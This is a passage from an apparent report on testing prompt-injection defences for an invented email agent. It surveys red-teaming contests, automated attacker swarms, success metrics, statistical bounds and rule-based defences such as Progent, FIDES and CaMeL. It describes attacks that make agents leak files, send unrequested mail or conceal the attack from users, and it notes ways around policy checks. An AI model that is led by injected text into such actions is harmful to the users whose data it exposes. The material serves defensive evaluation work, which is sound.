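Every model failed at least once. Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% against Kimi K2, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. In its own account, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI stresses that the models differed sharply and that the more capable ones were not uniformly safer.

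Only half a percent of attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found at least one working attack on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. They found at least one on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then wrote a final reply that gave the user no hint of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice the official success rate for attacks on it. Postroom's scope statement forbids files from reaching a stranger whether or not the user notices, so a test of Postroom would have to count every harmful action, even if the final reply revealed it.

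In other respects the contest favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. Gray Swan also asked the developers to switch off their separate filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. The rates therefore apply to models without those filters, under conditions that made attacks easier.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed a selection of 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Of the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. But none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. A laboratory that saves money by collecting its attacks on a weak model is therefore likely to pass strong products that other attacks would beat.

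Competitions are the hardest kind of test to repeat because nobody can reassemble the same crowd in the same mood. Gray Swan could run each attack only once, and when the team replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Even in a large competition, the results may depend on a few people. One participant submitted all 63 of the collected attacks that used a template telling the agent it was inside a simulation. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

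Success rates per attempt can also mislead when different people attack different products. In the contest behind *The Attacker Moves Second*, 28.8% of submissions beat an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 43.7% beat the same model with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but the gap could also be due to who took part and how hard they tried. Prizes also affect which attacks people write. That contest rewarded short payloads, which discourages the long, plausible business emails that OpenAI considers typical of the most effective real attacks.

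### Have human attackers reached their limit?

Google DeepMind's November 2026 report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, suggests that human attackers may have found nearly all the attacks they can against some models. It cites results in which less than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition worked against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

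This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the attacks were replays of a fixed set, however inventive the people who wrote them. Gray Swan also gives each participating developer the attacks on its own models, so developers may since have trained against them. The result shows that old human attacks lose their effectiveness within about a year, but not that a new crowd would fail. Gray Swan evidently still sees value in new attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, and a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in software that companies ship.

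The report's other claim, that stronger automated attackers still succeed, has better support. Google DeepMind ran 16 copies of a language model in eight teams of two. Each copy had 20 attempts, making 320 per scenario. The copies could post notes for one another and look up the best payloads so far, and they started with strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest resistance rate of any target, 66%, with Argon also acting as the attacker. Against the same attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in ten of the 100 scenarios, and three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, resisted in one each. All the Gemini models ran without their external defences.

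The results depended heavily on which model played the attacker. Argon resisted three weaker Gemini models in every scenario, with results counted after 150 attempts, but when Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios. A laboratory that used only the weaker attackers would have reported a perfect score and missed this vulnerability.

The attacker's memory also affects test results. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon's attacks in 35% of scenarios when Argon started without any strategies and kept none between scenarios, but in only 5% when Argon could save and reuse what had worked. If a laboratory lets its attacker learn from one customer's product before moving on to the next, the later customer faces a harder test.

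### Harmless actions as attack goals

In Google DeepMind's experiment, the attacker always tries to make the agent do a task from a field unrelated to the user's request, rather than steal anything. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker injects text to make it record blood pressure readings. An attack counts as a success only if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended details.

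The team uses harmless goals to test whether a model follows instructions from a web page, separately from whether it refuses harmful requests. A model may refuse to email out a password because the request looks like theft, but still follow other instructions from the page. The team adds that an attacker could do harm by combining innocent steps. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine tasks, but together they make up a ransomware attack.

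The objection is that a model's recognition of theft also protects the user, and this test deliberately removes that protection. Argon's 34 failures therefore can't be read as a 34% chance of losing data. The report contains one rough comparison. On 80 AgentDojo scenarios with openly malicious goals, a version of the same attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six, whereas that model had failed in 99 of the 100 scenarios with harmless goals. But the attacker in the AgentDojo test used a weaker model and had only 25 attempts, and Google's outside defences were on. The nature of the goals may explain some of the difference, but nobody can tell how much from these figures.

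The same problem affects the canteen menus in the office worker's inbox. An agent might forward menus to a stranger but refuse to forward a payroll file. A tester of Postroom should put both in the inbox, using invented names and salaries in the payroll file, and report the two results separately.

### A mix for Postroom

No single source of attacks is good enough for a certificate. The table shows a combination that would suit Postroom. The quantities are illustrative, and no standard prescribes them.

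| Part | What the tester does | What the result is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed public set | Runs 300 published payloads five times each and leaves the set unchanged for a year | Comparing products and versions; catching defences that fail against crude attacks |
| Secret set | Runs 200 unpublished payloads five times each and replaces a third of them every quarter | Finding out whether the builder has merely trained on the public set |
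| Adaptive attacker | Gives a named program 100 attempts per scenario, with its memory reset before each product | Measuring resistance to an attacker with a known budget |
| Human round | Pays 20 specialists for two weeks, tells them how Sieve works and rewards new kinds of attack | Finding weaknesses that the program missed |

The tester should publish the four results separately, never as an average. In an average, three hundred stale payloads would outweigh the few attacks that matter, and a builder could raise its score by asking for more of the easy ones. A defence should not pass on the public set alone, because the builder can practise on it, but failing that set is informative because most real attacks are still crude.

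The secret set should come mainly from attacks that have beaten robust products, because attacks that beat weak ones transfer poorly. The tester should first replay each payload on the product it originally beat and discard those that worked only by luck. It should also limit the number of payloads built on any one trick, or the set will fill up with rewordings, as the automated collections reported by Help Net Security did. Once a builder has seen a payload to fix the fault behind it, the payload is no longer secret and belongs in next year's public set. The body that holds the remaining secret payloads will need strict rules on who can see them.

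Human attackers should come last and start with the program's best attempts, so that they aren't paid to rediscover them. The attacks they find can go into the next secret set. Gray Swan similarly published the software for its benchmark but withheld most of the attacks. It released 95 that had worked against Qwen but failed against every closed model.

A builder whose product fails can complain that its rival faced a weaker attack program or less diligent human attackers. The complaint has some merit, because adaptive programs and people never attack two products in exactly the same way. The tester can reduce the problem by giving every product the same attack budget and having the same specialists attack several products in random order, with the products' names disguised. Gray Swan disguised the names of models for a similar reason. Some unfairness will remain, but that is better than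 a perfectly equal test that every product passes.

### Showing that the attackers were strong enough

Attackers may fail because the defence is good or because they lack skill. The tester needs evidence to determine which, and most of it has to come from targets other than the product being tested.

The tester should first run the same attackers on Postroom with Sieve switched off. If the attackers fail there too, their failure against the full product is no evidence that Sieve works. The tester should also include defences with known weaknesses. Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasonable choice because the search program beat it in 99% of scenarios, typically in about 14 attempts. An attacker that still struggles against it when given 100 attempts is probably set up incorrectly.

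Beating a weak defence is only a minimum requirement. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini 3.6 Flash attacked a copy of itself and succeeded in 83% of scenarios, so it would have easily passed such a check. Yet it never beat Argon, while a stronger attacker did. The tester therefore needs a range of comparison targets, including at least one that only good attackers have beaten, and should replace them as models improve.

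Another check is to plant a weakness. The tester could prepare a copy of Postroom in which Sieve silently ignores calendar invitations, and give it to the attackers without mentioning the change. If neither the program nor the specialists find the weakness, they would probably have missed a real one of that kind. This takes extra time, but it tests the attackers on the product itself.

The tester should also publish how successful attacks accumulated as the number of attempts grew. In Google DeepMind's experiment, successful attacks on Argon more than doubled between 150 attempts and 320, so a tester who stopped at 150 would have missed more than half of them. A flat curve can be falsely reassuring, because an attack program may have stopped finding new approaches. The search program's results in *The Attacker Moves Second* usually levelled off well before its limit, and people then broke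 the scenarios it had failed to break.

The laboratory should set the pass marks for its attackers before the test begins. If the attackers miss them, the laboratory should report the test as inconclusive, however well the product scored, and repeat it with better attackers before anyone issues a certificate.

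## Measuring security, uncertainty and lost usefulness

A laboratory can calculate very different attack success rates from the same record of attempts. Participants in Gray Swan's contest saw how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. The 8,648 successes amount to 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of those submitted. Dziemian and colleagues report the lower figure, which counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure. That is reasonable, since participants could win a prize by submitting a working attack. But comparing the 3.2% with another test's rate per submission would be badly misleading.

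Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison of this sort between jailbreaks, which users employ to get a model to comply with their own harmful requests. A new method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The researchers who ran the comparison generated 392 responses per request for the new method and judged the most promising, but generated only one for the old method. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

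### Four measures of security

*Success per attempt* is the share of attack attempts that succeed. A buyer can use it to estimate the chance that one hostile email works, if real attackers resemble those in the test.

*Success within k attempts* is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first *k* attempts works. It is a suitable measure when an attacker can keep trying, and it is meaningful only if the tester states *k*. A large *k* can also be realistic when the attacker acts only once. *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that a payload planted once in a shared page or document can affect many agents. If a hundred employees' agents read the same poisoned file, the attacker gets a hundred attempts.

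*Attempts to first success* measures how much work an attacker needs to do. Testers often calculate it misleadingly, by averaging only the cases in which the attacker eventually succeeded. In *IterInject* (2026), an automated attacker needed an average of 6.2 rounds against the model GLM-5.1 and 1.6 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But it succeeded in only 86 of 248 cases against GLM-5.1, and the average leaves out the other 162. A better figure is the median over all cases, with each unsuccessful one counted as more than the attempt limit, such as "more than 100". Testers should also record money and working hours, because an attempt can take anything from a free email to a day of a specialist's time.

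*Severity-weighted loss* multiplies the chance of each bad outcome by how severe it would be. CAISI recommends looking at malicious tasks separately because they differ in severity. The average over its five tasks included both sending an innocuous email to a stranger and running a malicious script, which would let an attacker mount other attacks.

Suppose a leak of the canteen menus costs a company $10 and a leak of the payroll file costs $50,000. One agent leaks the menus in 10% of attack attempts and the payroll file in 0.5%. A rival leaks each in 2%. If the tester makes equal numbers of attempts at both files, the first agent has the worse average attack success rate, at 5.25% against 2%, but its expected loss per attempt is about $126, compared with $500 for the rival. The cost of each leak depends on the customer, so the tester should publish a rate for each outcome and let buyers apply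 their own costs.

### Why an average hides repeated attacks

Suppose each attempt on Postroom independently has a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

If half the scenarios are instead immune and each attempt on the other half has a 2% chance of success, the average is still 1%. Within 100 attempts, however, the attacker breaks about 87% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 43% of all scenarios. In general, if each attempt on scenario *i* has a success chance of *pᵢ*, the share broken within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ over the scenarios. Using the average chance in the formula gives a figure that is too high whenever the scenarios' chances differ.

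The two versions of Postroom also need different repairs. The builder of the second could find out what the vulnerable scenarios have in common and fix that. The average number of attempts to first success would wrongly make the second version look less secure. An attacker with unlimited attempts needs an average of about 100 to succeed in each scenario of the first version and only 50 in each vulnerable scenario of the second, but attacks never succeed in the other half of the second version's scenarios. Laboratories should therefore publish results for each scenario as well as the average.

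Real results show the same unevenness. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan's strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, so some cases must have been much harder than others. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Equal, independent odds would give about 3% within 15.

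An attacker that learns from its failures can push the figure above the formula's estimate, because its later attempts are better than its first. A laboratory that wants the figure for 100 attempts therefore has to run 100 attempts instead of relying on the formula.

Results also depend on what counts as another attempt. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes tests on a very small open model and estimates a 99.6% probability that it would obey an injected instruction at least once in ten attempts. If the attacker sends the same prompt ten times, the estimate falls to 93.6%, because a prompt that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again. Adding a warning to the developer's instructions lowered the ten-attempt estimate only slightly, from 99.6% to 99.4%.

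*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack many times, with no memory of earlier runs, and calculating its success rate. A tester can then distinguish an attack that works eight times in ten from one that succeeded once by chance, and the builder should usually defend against the more reliable attack first.

Testers also need equal numbers of attempts when they compare kinds of attack. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) counted a case as broken if any attack on it worked, but each case had at most three attacks with one kind of goal and up to fifteen with the others. The paper therefore also calculated the share of cases each kind would break with the same number of randomly chosen attacks per case. If *x* of the *n* attacks on a case work, the chance that a random *k* of them include a working one is 1 − C(*n* − *x*, *k*)/C(*n*,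 *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For example, if 3 of 15 attacks work, using all 15 is certain to break the case, but a random three have only a 52% chance. The formula applies only to fixed sets of attacks, because the order of attempts matters with an adaptive attacker and the tester can't shuffle them.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

All these measures depend on deciding which attempts succeeded. The most dependable method is usually a program that checks the state of the system afterwards. For Postroom, it could search outgoing mail and any outside image addresses the display loaded for the text of the payroll file. The program gives consistent results, but it can only find what its author thought to look for. If the agent sends the salaries as a rewritten table, a search for the exact text will miss it. The program may also report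 a theft when the user asked for the file to be sent to an outsider.

A second language model can judge from the record of a run whether the attack succeeded. This copes better with rewording than a rule-based check does, but the two methods can disagree about the same runs. In *INFUSE*, a model judged 19.6% of attacks successful on average, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. The averages don't show which was right. A judge that reads the whole record also reads the payload, which could mislead it as well as the agent.

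Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors affect the measured success rate of attacks. If *a* is the true success rate, *d* the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes and *f* the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes, the expected measured rate is *da* + *f*(1 − *a*). In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the results correctly for each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures arise if the judge labels 76% of successes and 16% of failures as successes on one system, and 90% and 30% on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite another team's finding that two kinds of judge often misclassified a safe response typical of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. A laboratory should therefore measure its judge's errors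 separately for each product.

Under this formula, false successes can outnumber real ones when a defence is good. Suppose the true attack success rate is 0.2%, and the judge recognises 95% of successes but counts 1% of failures as successes. The measured rate would be about 1.2%, and most of the reported successes would be mistakes. When there are few reported successes, a person should check them all. A person should also read a random sample of the reported failures, because checking the successes alone can only lower the measured rate.

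People can recognise a misleading reply or an unrequested message that no program could define in advance. But they are slow and get tired, and two careful reviewers may disagree, especially when the attacker's goal is vague. *SearchInject* (2026) reports tests in which injected text asked a model to do things such as encode its answer. Five answers first counted as hijacks did not contain the requested encoding. The final count was no confirmed hijacks in 1,248 judgments, with 48 unresolved. The unresolved judgments came from the same four loosely specified cases in every condition. The paper therefore does not claim that every attack failed. It also does not estimate how much its defence helped, because there were no confirmed hijacks without the defence either.

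In most of its contest, Gray Swan used a program to check for the harmful action and a model to score the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as hiding the attack. The reply had to score above 7 on every criterion. The organisers chose that threshold based on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

For Postroom, a program could check where files went, and two reviewers who don't know which version they are seeing could decide whether the user requested each message. The laboratory should write the rule for success before the attacks begin, with examples of borderline cases, and publish how often the reviewers disagreed.

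### What a test with no successful attacks proves

If every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, and it is close to 3/*n*. If the true rate were above the bound, a test with no successes would occur less than 5% of the time.

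If all 300 attack attempts fail, the tester can support a claim that the success rate is below about 1%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those are a fair sample of similar scenarios, the same attackers could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of such scenarios.

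Small tests leave more uncertainty when the result is in the middle of the range. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* warns that its groups of 24 samples have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. A tester would need about 380 samples per group to reduce the margin to five points. Comparisons between products need even more care. If attackers succeed in 4% of 300 attempts on one product and 2% of 300 on another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

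#### Repeated attempts on the same scenario

These calculations assume that every attempt provides new information. Twenty attempts on one scenario usually provide less information than one attempt on each of twenty scenarios, because the repeated attempts share tools, a user request and often a trick.

Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, which is 0 if attempts on the same scenario are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always end the same way. To find the equivalent number of independent attempts, the tester divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and *r* is the correlation. If a laboratory tries 50 scenarios 20 times each and assumes a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so its 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 149 independent ones. If none succeeds, the upper bound is about 2%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000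 independent attempts.

Running the same scenarios more often barely improves the estimate. If the laboratory made 200 attempts on each of the 50 scenarios, the resulting 10,000 attempts would be only as informative as about 165 independent ones. If it instead spread the original thousand over 500 scenarios, with two attempts on each, they would be as informative as about 770. Repeated attempts are useful for measuring what a persistent attacker can do, but they can't show how the agent would behave in other situations.

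The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a test with no successful attacks can't be used to check it, because every attempt had the same outcome. The tester could estimate the correlation from runs with Sieve switched off. A more cautious tester could count each of the 50 scenarios as a single attempt, which would put the upper bound near 6%.

Published margins of error often understate the uncertainty. Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools, with a 95% range from 4.68% to 4.96%. A range that narrow would require roughly 90,000 independent attempts, but these attempts came from at most 464 people working on 18 scenarios. Narisetty and colleagues report a success rate of 2.6%, with a spread of only 0.04 percentage points across three runs. The runs used identical tasks and settings that remove most of the model's randomness. The small spread shows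 that the experiment is repeatable, but not whether its eight user tasks per application represent real work.

#### The bound applies only to the attackers in the test

More attempts can't remove one other uncertainty, which is how the defence would fare against a better attack. The bound only describes what would happen if the same attackers carried on in the same way. PIGuard, for example, had a perfect score against a fixed template before a search program beat it. Eighty scenarios without a successful attack would have given an upper bound of about 4%, but that bound would have applied only to that template.

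Even a strong attacker may work better against some models than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on 85 recorded agent runs. The tester replays each run up to the point of injection, inserts Shade's payload and checks whether the model achieves the attacker's goal in its next turn. The report urges caution in comparing models because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, and because replaying a run on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour. A low attack success rate for Beam might partly reflect Shade's training against Claude models.

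A laboratory should therefore name the attackers in the same sentence as the bound. The claim "below 1% with 95% confidence" is incomplete unless it also says that the rate is per attempt and specifies the attacking program, its budget and the kind of scenarios tested, so that another laboratory could check it.

### Measuring lost usefulness

A guardrail that withheld every email from Postroom would stop every attack, because no stranger's instruction would reach the model, but the office worker would get no summaries. A test that counted only successful attacks would rank this guardrail first. Testing therefore has to fail any defence that leaves the agent unable to do its work, whatever its attack success rate.

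The simplest check is to measure utility without an attack. The tester runs the same legitimate tasks with the defence on and off and counts how many the agent completes correctly. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and Protect AI, two of the filters that looked strongest against fixed attacks, reduced the number of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model. The filters removed harmless content the agent needed.

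Utility under attack is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes while a payload is present. An agent may ignore the injected instruction but also abandon the user's task, which would satisfy an attacker who only wants to disrupt a company's work. In the tests by Narisetty and colleagues, agents under attack completed 45% of tasks without a defence and 27% with Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against rules. The rate stayed at 31.9% in banking but fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in the messaging application.

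Testers should count false positives by item and by task. If a guardrail flags 1% of harmless documents and a task requires the agent to read 20 of them, there is an 18% chance that it will flag at least one. The effect depends on what the product does with flagged items. If it removes them, losing one of 20 search results may not matter, but losing the one email that cancels a meeting does.

Delay varies widely between defences. Wu and Maslowski (2025) report in *CourtGuard* that a language model running on a local computer can take several seconds to classify one prompt, while a small specialised detector takes around 0.02 seconds. To save time, they suggest running their own detector alongside the application, provided the application doesn't alter anything until the detector finishes. Postroom can send mail, so it would have to wait. Some defences also need much more computation. Narisetty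 and colleagues found that Progent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. The tester should report both the typical delay and the slowest few per cent of delays, because people are more likely to switch off a defence that occasionally freezes.

Tests should count requests for human approval separately. A product that asks the user before every outgoing message can have a very low attack success rate, but it relies partly on the user for security. Narisetty and colleagues propose measuring how often a product makes such requests, and warn that frequent requests cause fatigue and let attackers target the user with deception. Progent's developers tested it with a simulated user who approves everything. A laboratory could report two attack success rates, one with a user who always approves and one with a user who rejects every request that the attacker caused. The rate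 for a real user would fall between the two.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

The proportion of alerts that are genuine depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a guardrail detects 95% of injections and flags 1% of harmless documents. In a million documents, 100 contain injections and 999,900 are harmless. The guardrail misses five injections and raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is genuine.

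For half of the alerts to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to drop from one in a hundred to about one in 10,500. Raising the detection rate wouldn't be enough, because a guardrail that caught all 100 injections in the million pages would still raise 9,999 false alerts. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on roughly one in 124,000 pages on the public web. At that rate, a million pages would produce only about eight true alerts.

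Benchmarks understate the share of alerts that are false because attacks make up far more of a benchmark than of a real mailbox. Wu and Maslowski asked Google's small Gemma 3 model to classify prompts from a public benchmark. It caught 98.6% of the attacks but recognised only 41.9% of the harmless prompts as harmless. Still, 53% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, because attacks made up about two-fifths of the benchmark, a share inferred from these rates. With the same error rates and one attack in every 10,000 prompts, only about one alert in 5,900 would be genuine.

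These were jailbreak prompts and the model was not a specialised detector, so the figures don't describe a good commercial guardrail. But they show why a tester needs a separate, large collection of ordinary material. It should include the harmless messages that are hardest for guardrails to classify, such as a colleague's email full of instructions. In Wu and Maslowski's tests, the Gemma model let through 58.5% of harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini let through 99.1%. However, Phi-4-mini caught only 17.4% of the hostile emails in another set, compared with 95.7% for Gemma.

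A guardrail can be useful even when most of its alerts are false. Ten thousand false alerts per million emails may be tolerable if the agent can still read flagged emails without permission to use tools, but not if a security team has to read each one. A company that criminals are targeting will also receive more injections than average. Laboratories should therefore publish the detection and false positive rates separately, so that a buyer can apply them to its own traffic.

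### A results table for Postroom

The following table shows these measures for the invented email agent, using invented numbers. The adaptive program had 60 scenarios, 20 for each of three forbidden outcomes. Each payload, scenario, task or item counts as one observation in the ranges, so repeated runs don't make them look more precise.

| Measure | Sieve off | Sieve on | 95% range, Sieve on |
|---|---|---|---|
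| Public set: payloads that worked in at least one of five runs | 27 of 300 | 3 of 300 (1%) | 0.3–2.9% |
| Secret set: payloads that worked in at least one of five runs | 92 of 200 | 11 of 200 (5.5%) | 3–10% |
| Adaptive program: scenarios broken within 1 attempt | 9 of 60 | 1 of 60 (2%) | 0–9% |
| Within 10 attempts | 24 of 60 | 4 of 60 (7%) | 3–16% |
| Within 100 attempts | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 (20%) | 12–32% |
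| Canteen menus sent out, within 100 | 17 of 20 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 18–57% |
| Payroll file sent out, within 100 | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3–30% |
| Unrequested message sent, within 100 | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 (15%) | 5–36% |
| Median attempts to first success, all 60 scenarios | 19 | More than 100 | Not calculated |
| Human round: scenarios broken | Not run | 17 of 60; first success after 7 hours | None, as people chose their own scenarios |
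| Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | 364 of 400 (91%) | 344 of 400 (86%) | 82–89% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, public payload present | 255 of 300 (85%) | 237 of 300 (79%) | 74–83% |
| Harmless items flagged | Does not apply | 40 of 10,000 (0.4%) | 0.3–0.5% |
| Added delay per task | Does not apply | Median 1.2 seconds; over 6 seconds in 5% of tasks | Not calculated |
| Requests for approval | None | None; confirmation is off in the tested settings | Does not apply |

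Sieve clearly helps, since the program broke 41 scenarios without it and 12 with it. But Sieve also reduced the share of tasks completed from 91% to 86%. False positives could account for most of that fall, because at a rate of 0.4%, a summary of twelve harmless messages has almost a 5% chance of missing one.

The payroll row matters most to many buyers, and it has one of the widest ranges. With 20 scenarios, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 3% or as high as 30%. To get a margin of about five percentage points around 10%, a laboratory would need about 140 payroll scenarios. It could offset the extra runs by running fewer repetitions of the public set, where the result is already fairly precise.

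Fifteen rows are a lot for a buyer choosing between six products, so there is a case for a single score. Few purchasing departments employ someone who can interpret a confidence range, and a long table lets a seller advertise its best row and ignore the others. Without a common format, though, buyers can end up with results they can't compare. When VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.8 covered prompt injection in four kinds of use and gave results for repeated attempts. OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one kind of use, based on known attacks, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3.

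To combine security and usefulness in a single score, a laboratory must decide how many lost emails are as bad as one stolen payroll file, and a bank and a bakery would answer differently. Combined scores can also reward the wrong product. Wu and Maslowski calculate F1, a standard score that combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alerts that are correct. Of the three models they used as simple detectors, Gemma had the highest F1 but was the least suited to an office, because it flagged more than half of all harmless prompts.

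The laboratory should publish the whole profile in the same format for every product, and should not let a strong result in one row offset a weak result in another. If buyers need a shorter summary for a first selection, the laboratory could publish two figures together: the share of payroll scenarios broken within 100 attempts and the share of legitimate tasks completed. A builder who improved the first figure by blocking everything would reduce the second to zero.

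## Testing defences that restrict what an agent can do

A laboratory can learn how good Sieve is only by feeding it emails, because nobody can tell from a trained filter's internal workings which emails it will miss. With system-level defences, an assessor can read the rules as well as attack them. These fixed rules limit what an agent may do, even if an attacker has already persuaded the model. Three research systems, Progent, FIDES and CaMeL, apply such rules in different ways and leave different gaps.

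### A tool call in Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks her agent to follow the instructions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". Before the agent acts, a language model uses her request to write a policy that permits only one call, a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to her own Slack account, so the model proposes also allowing the tools for reading mail, looking up her Slack name and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the name, the model restricts posts to that recipient.

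One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the agent calls the tool that sends mail. Ordinary software between the agent and its tools intercepts the call. It checks the rules that forbid calls first, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers. No rule covers sending mail, so the software returns an error, and the agent goes on to post its summary.

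The policy can grow to permit more calls during a task, and the model that proposes the changes reads the same hostile emails as the agent. Progent therefore passes each proposed policy to a solver, a program that can check whether a logical statement holds for every possible value. If the old policy already permitted every call that the new one permits, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise a person or a preset rule has to approve it. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval.

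That guarantee doesn't show that the first policy was right or that the approver decides well. It also allows some harmful changes. In the example, the policy briefly permits Slack posts to anyone. If hostile text at that point led the model to restrict posts to the attacker's account, the change would count as narrowing the policy and need no approval.

In their main tests, Shi and colleagues assumed a user who approves every expansion, and attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Such a user makes the solver's check irrelevant, so the result mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still relies on a model to ignore hostile text in tool results, which is true in this setting. The first policy is less exposed because the model writes it before reading anything untrusted.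 Without any later updates, that policy reduced attack success to 2.5%.

### An email in FIDES and CaMeL

FIDES, from Microsoft, controls where data can go (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). It attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is. Only people who may read all the pieces may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

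Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her last three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The mail tool returns the emails labelled untrusted. FIDES stores them in a variable and shows only the variable's name to the planning model, which chooses the agent's actions. The planning model calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the emails. FIDES labels the summary untrusted too and stores it in another variable. The planning model then calls the messaging tool, taking the recipient from the user's request and passing the second variable as the text.

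Before running the call, FIDES checks that the decision to send and the choice of recipient are trusted. Both are trusted here because no untrusted text has reached the planning model. The policy can allow untrusted text in the message itself, and can also require that the colleague have permission to read the emails. If the planning model had opened the emails directly, its whole context would have become untrusted and FIDES would have blocked the message.

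Some tasks depend on what an email says, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if somebody has asked for one. For these tasks, FIDES can limit the second model to answering yes or no and let the planning model see the answer. A yes or no is too short to contain an injected instruction, but an attacker's email may still determine which answer the second model gives.

Costa and colleagues prove that, if the labels are correct, secret data can't flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to see it. An observer may still infer something about the data from which tools the agent calls, or when it calls them. A stronger guarantee would also cover the choice of tools, but then the agent could use almost no publicly visible tools after reading a secret.

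CaMeL also keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls the "Dual LLM pattern". As Ma and colleagues describe it, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, and another reads untrusted data but can't call tools. As the program runs, CaMeL checks where each argument of a tool call came from. Injected text therefore can't add a step to the program, but it can influence the values the steps use, as far as CaMeL's policies allow. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two indirect leaks in their own system, one of which an attacker triggers by causing an error.

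### What the guarantees leave open

An attacker can do harm through actions that the rules permit. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need no more permissions than the user's task does, such as tricking a shopping agent into favouring the attacker's product. Suppose a user tells her agent to pay a bill on which an attacker has changed the account number. Progent has to permit the payment tool, and its policy-writing model may well take the account number from the bill. A system that checks where the number came from can block this payment, but it may also block payment of a genuine bill, because that number comes from outside too.

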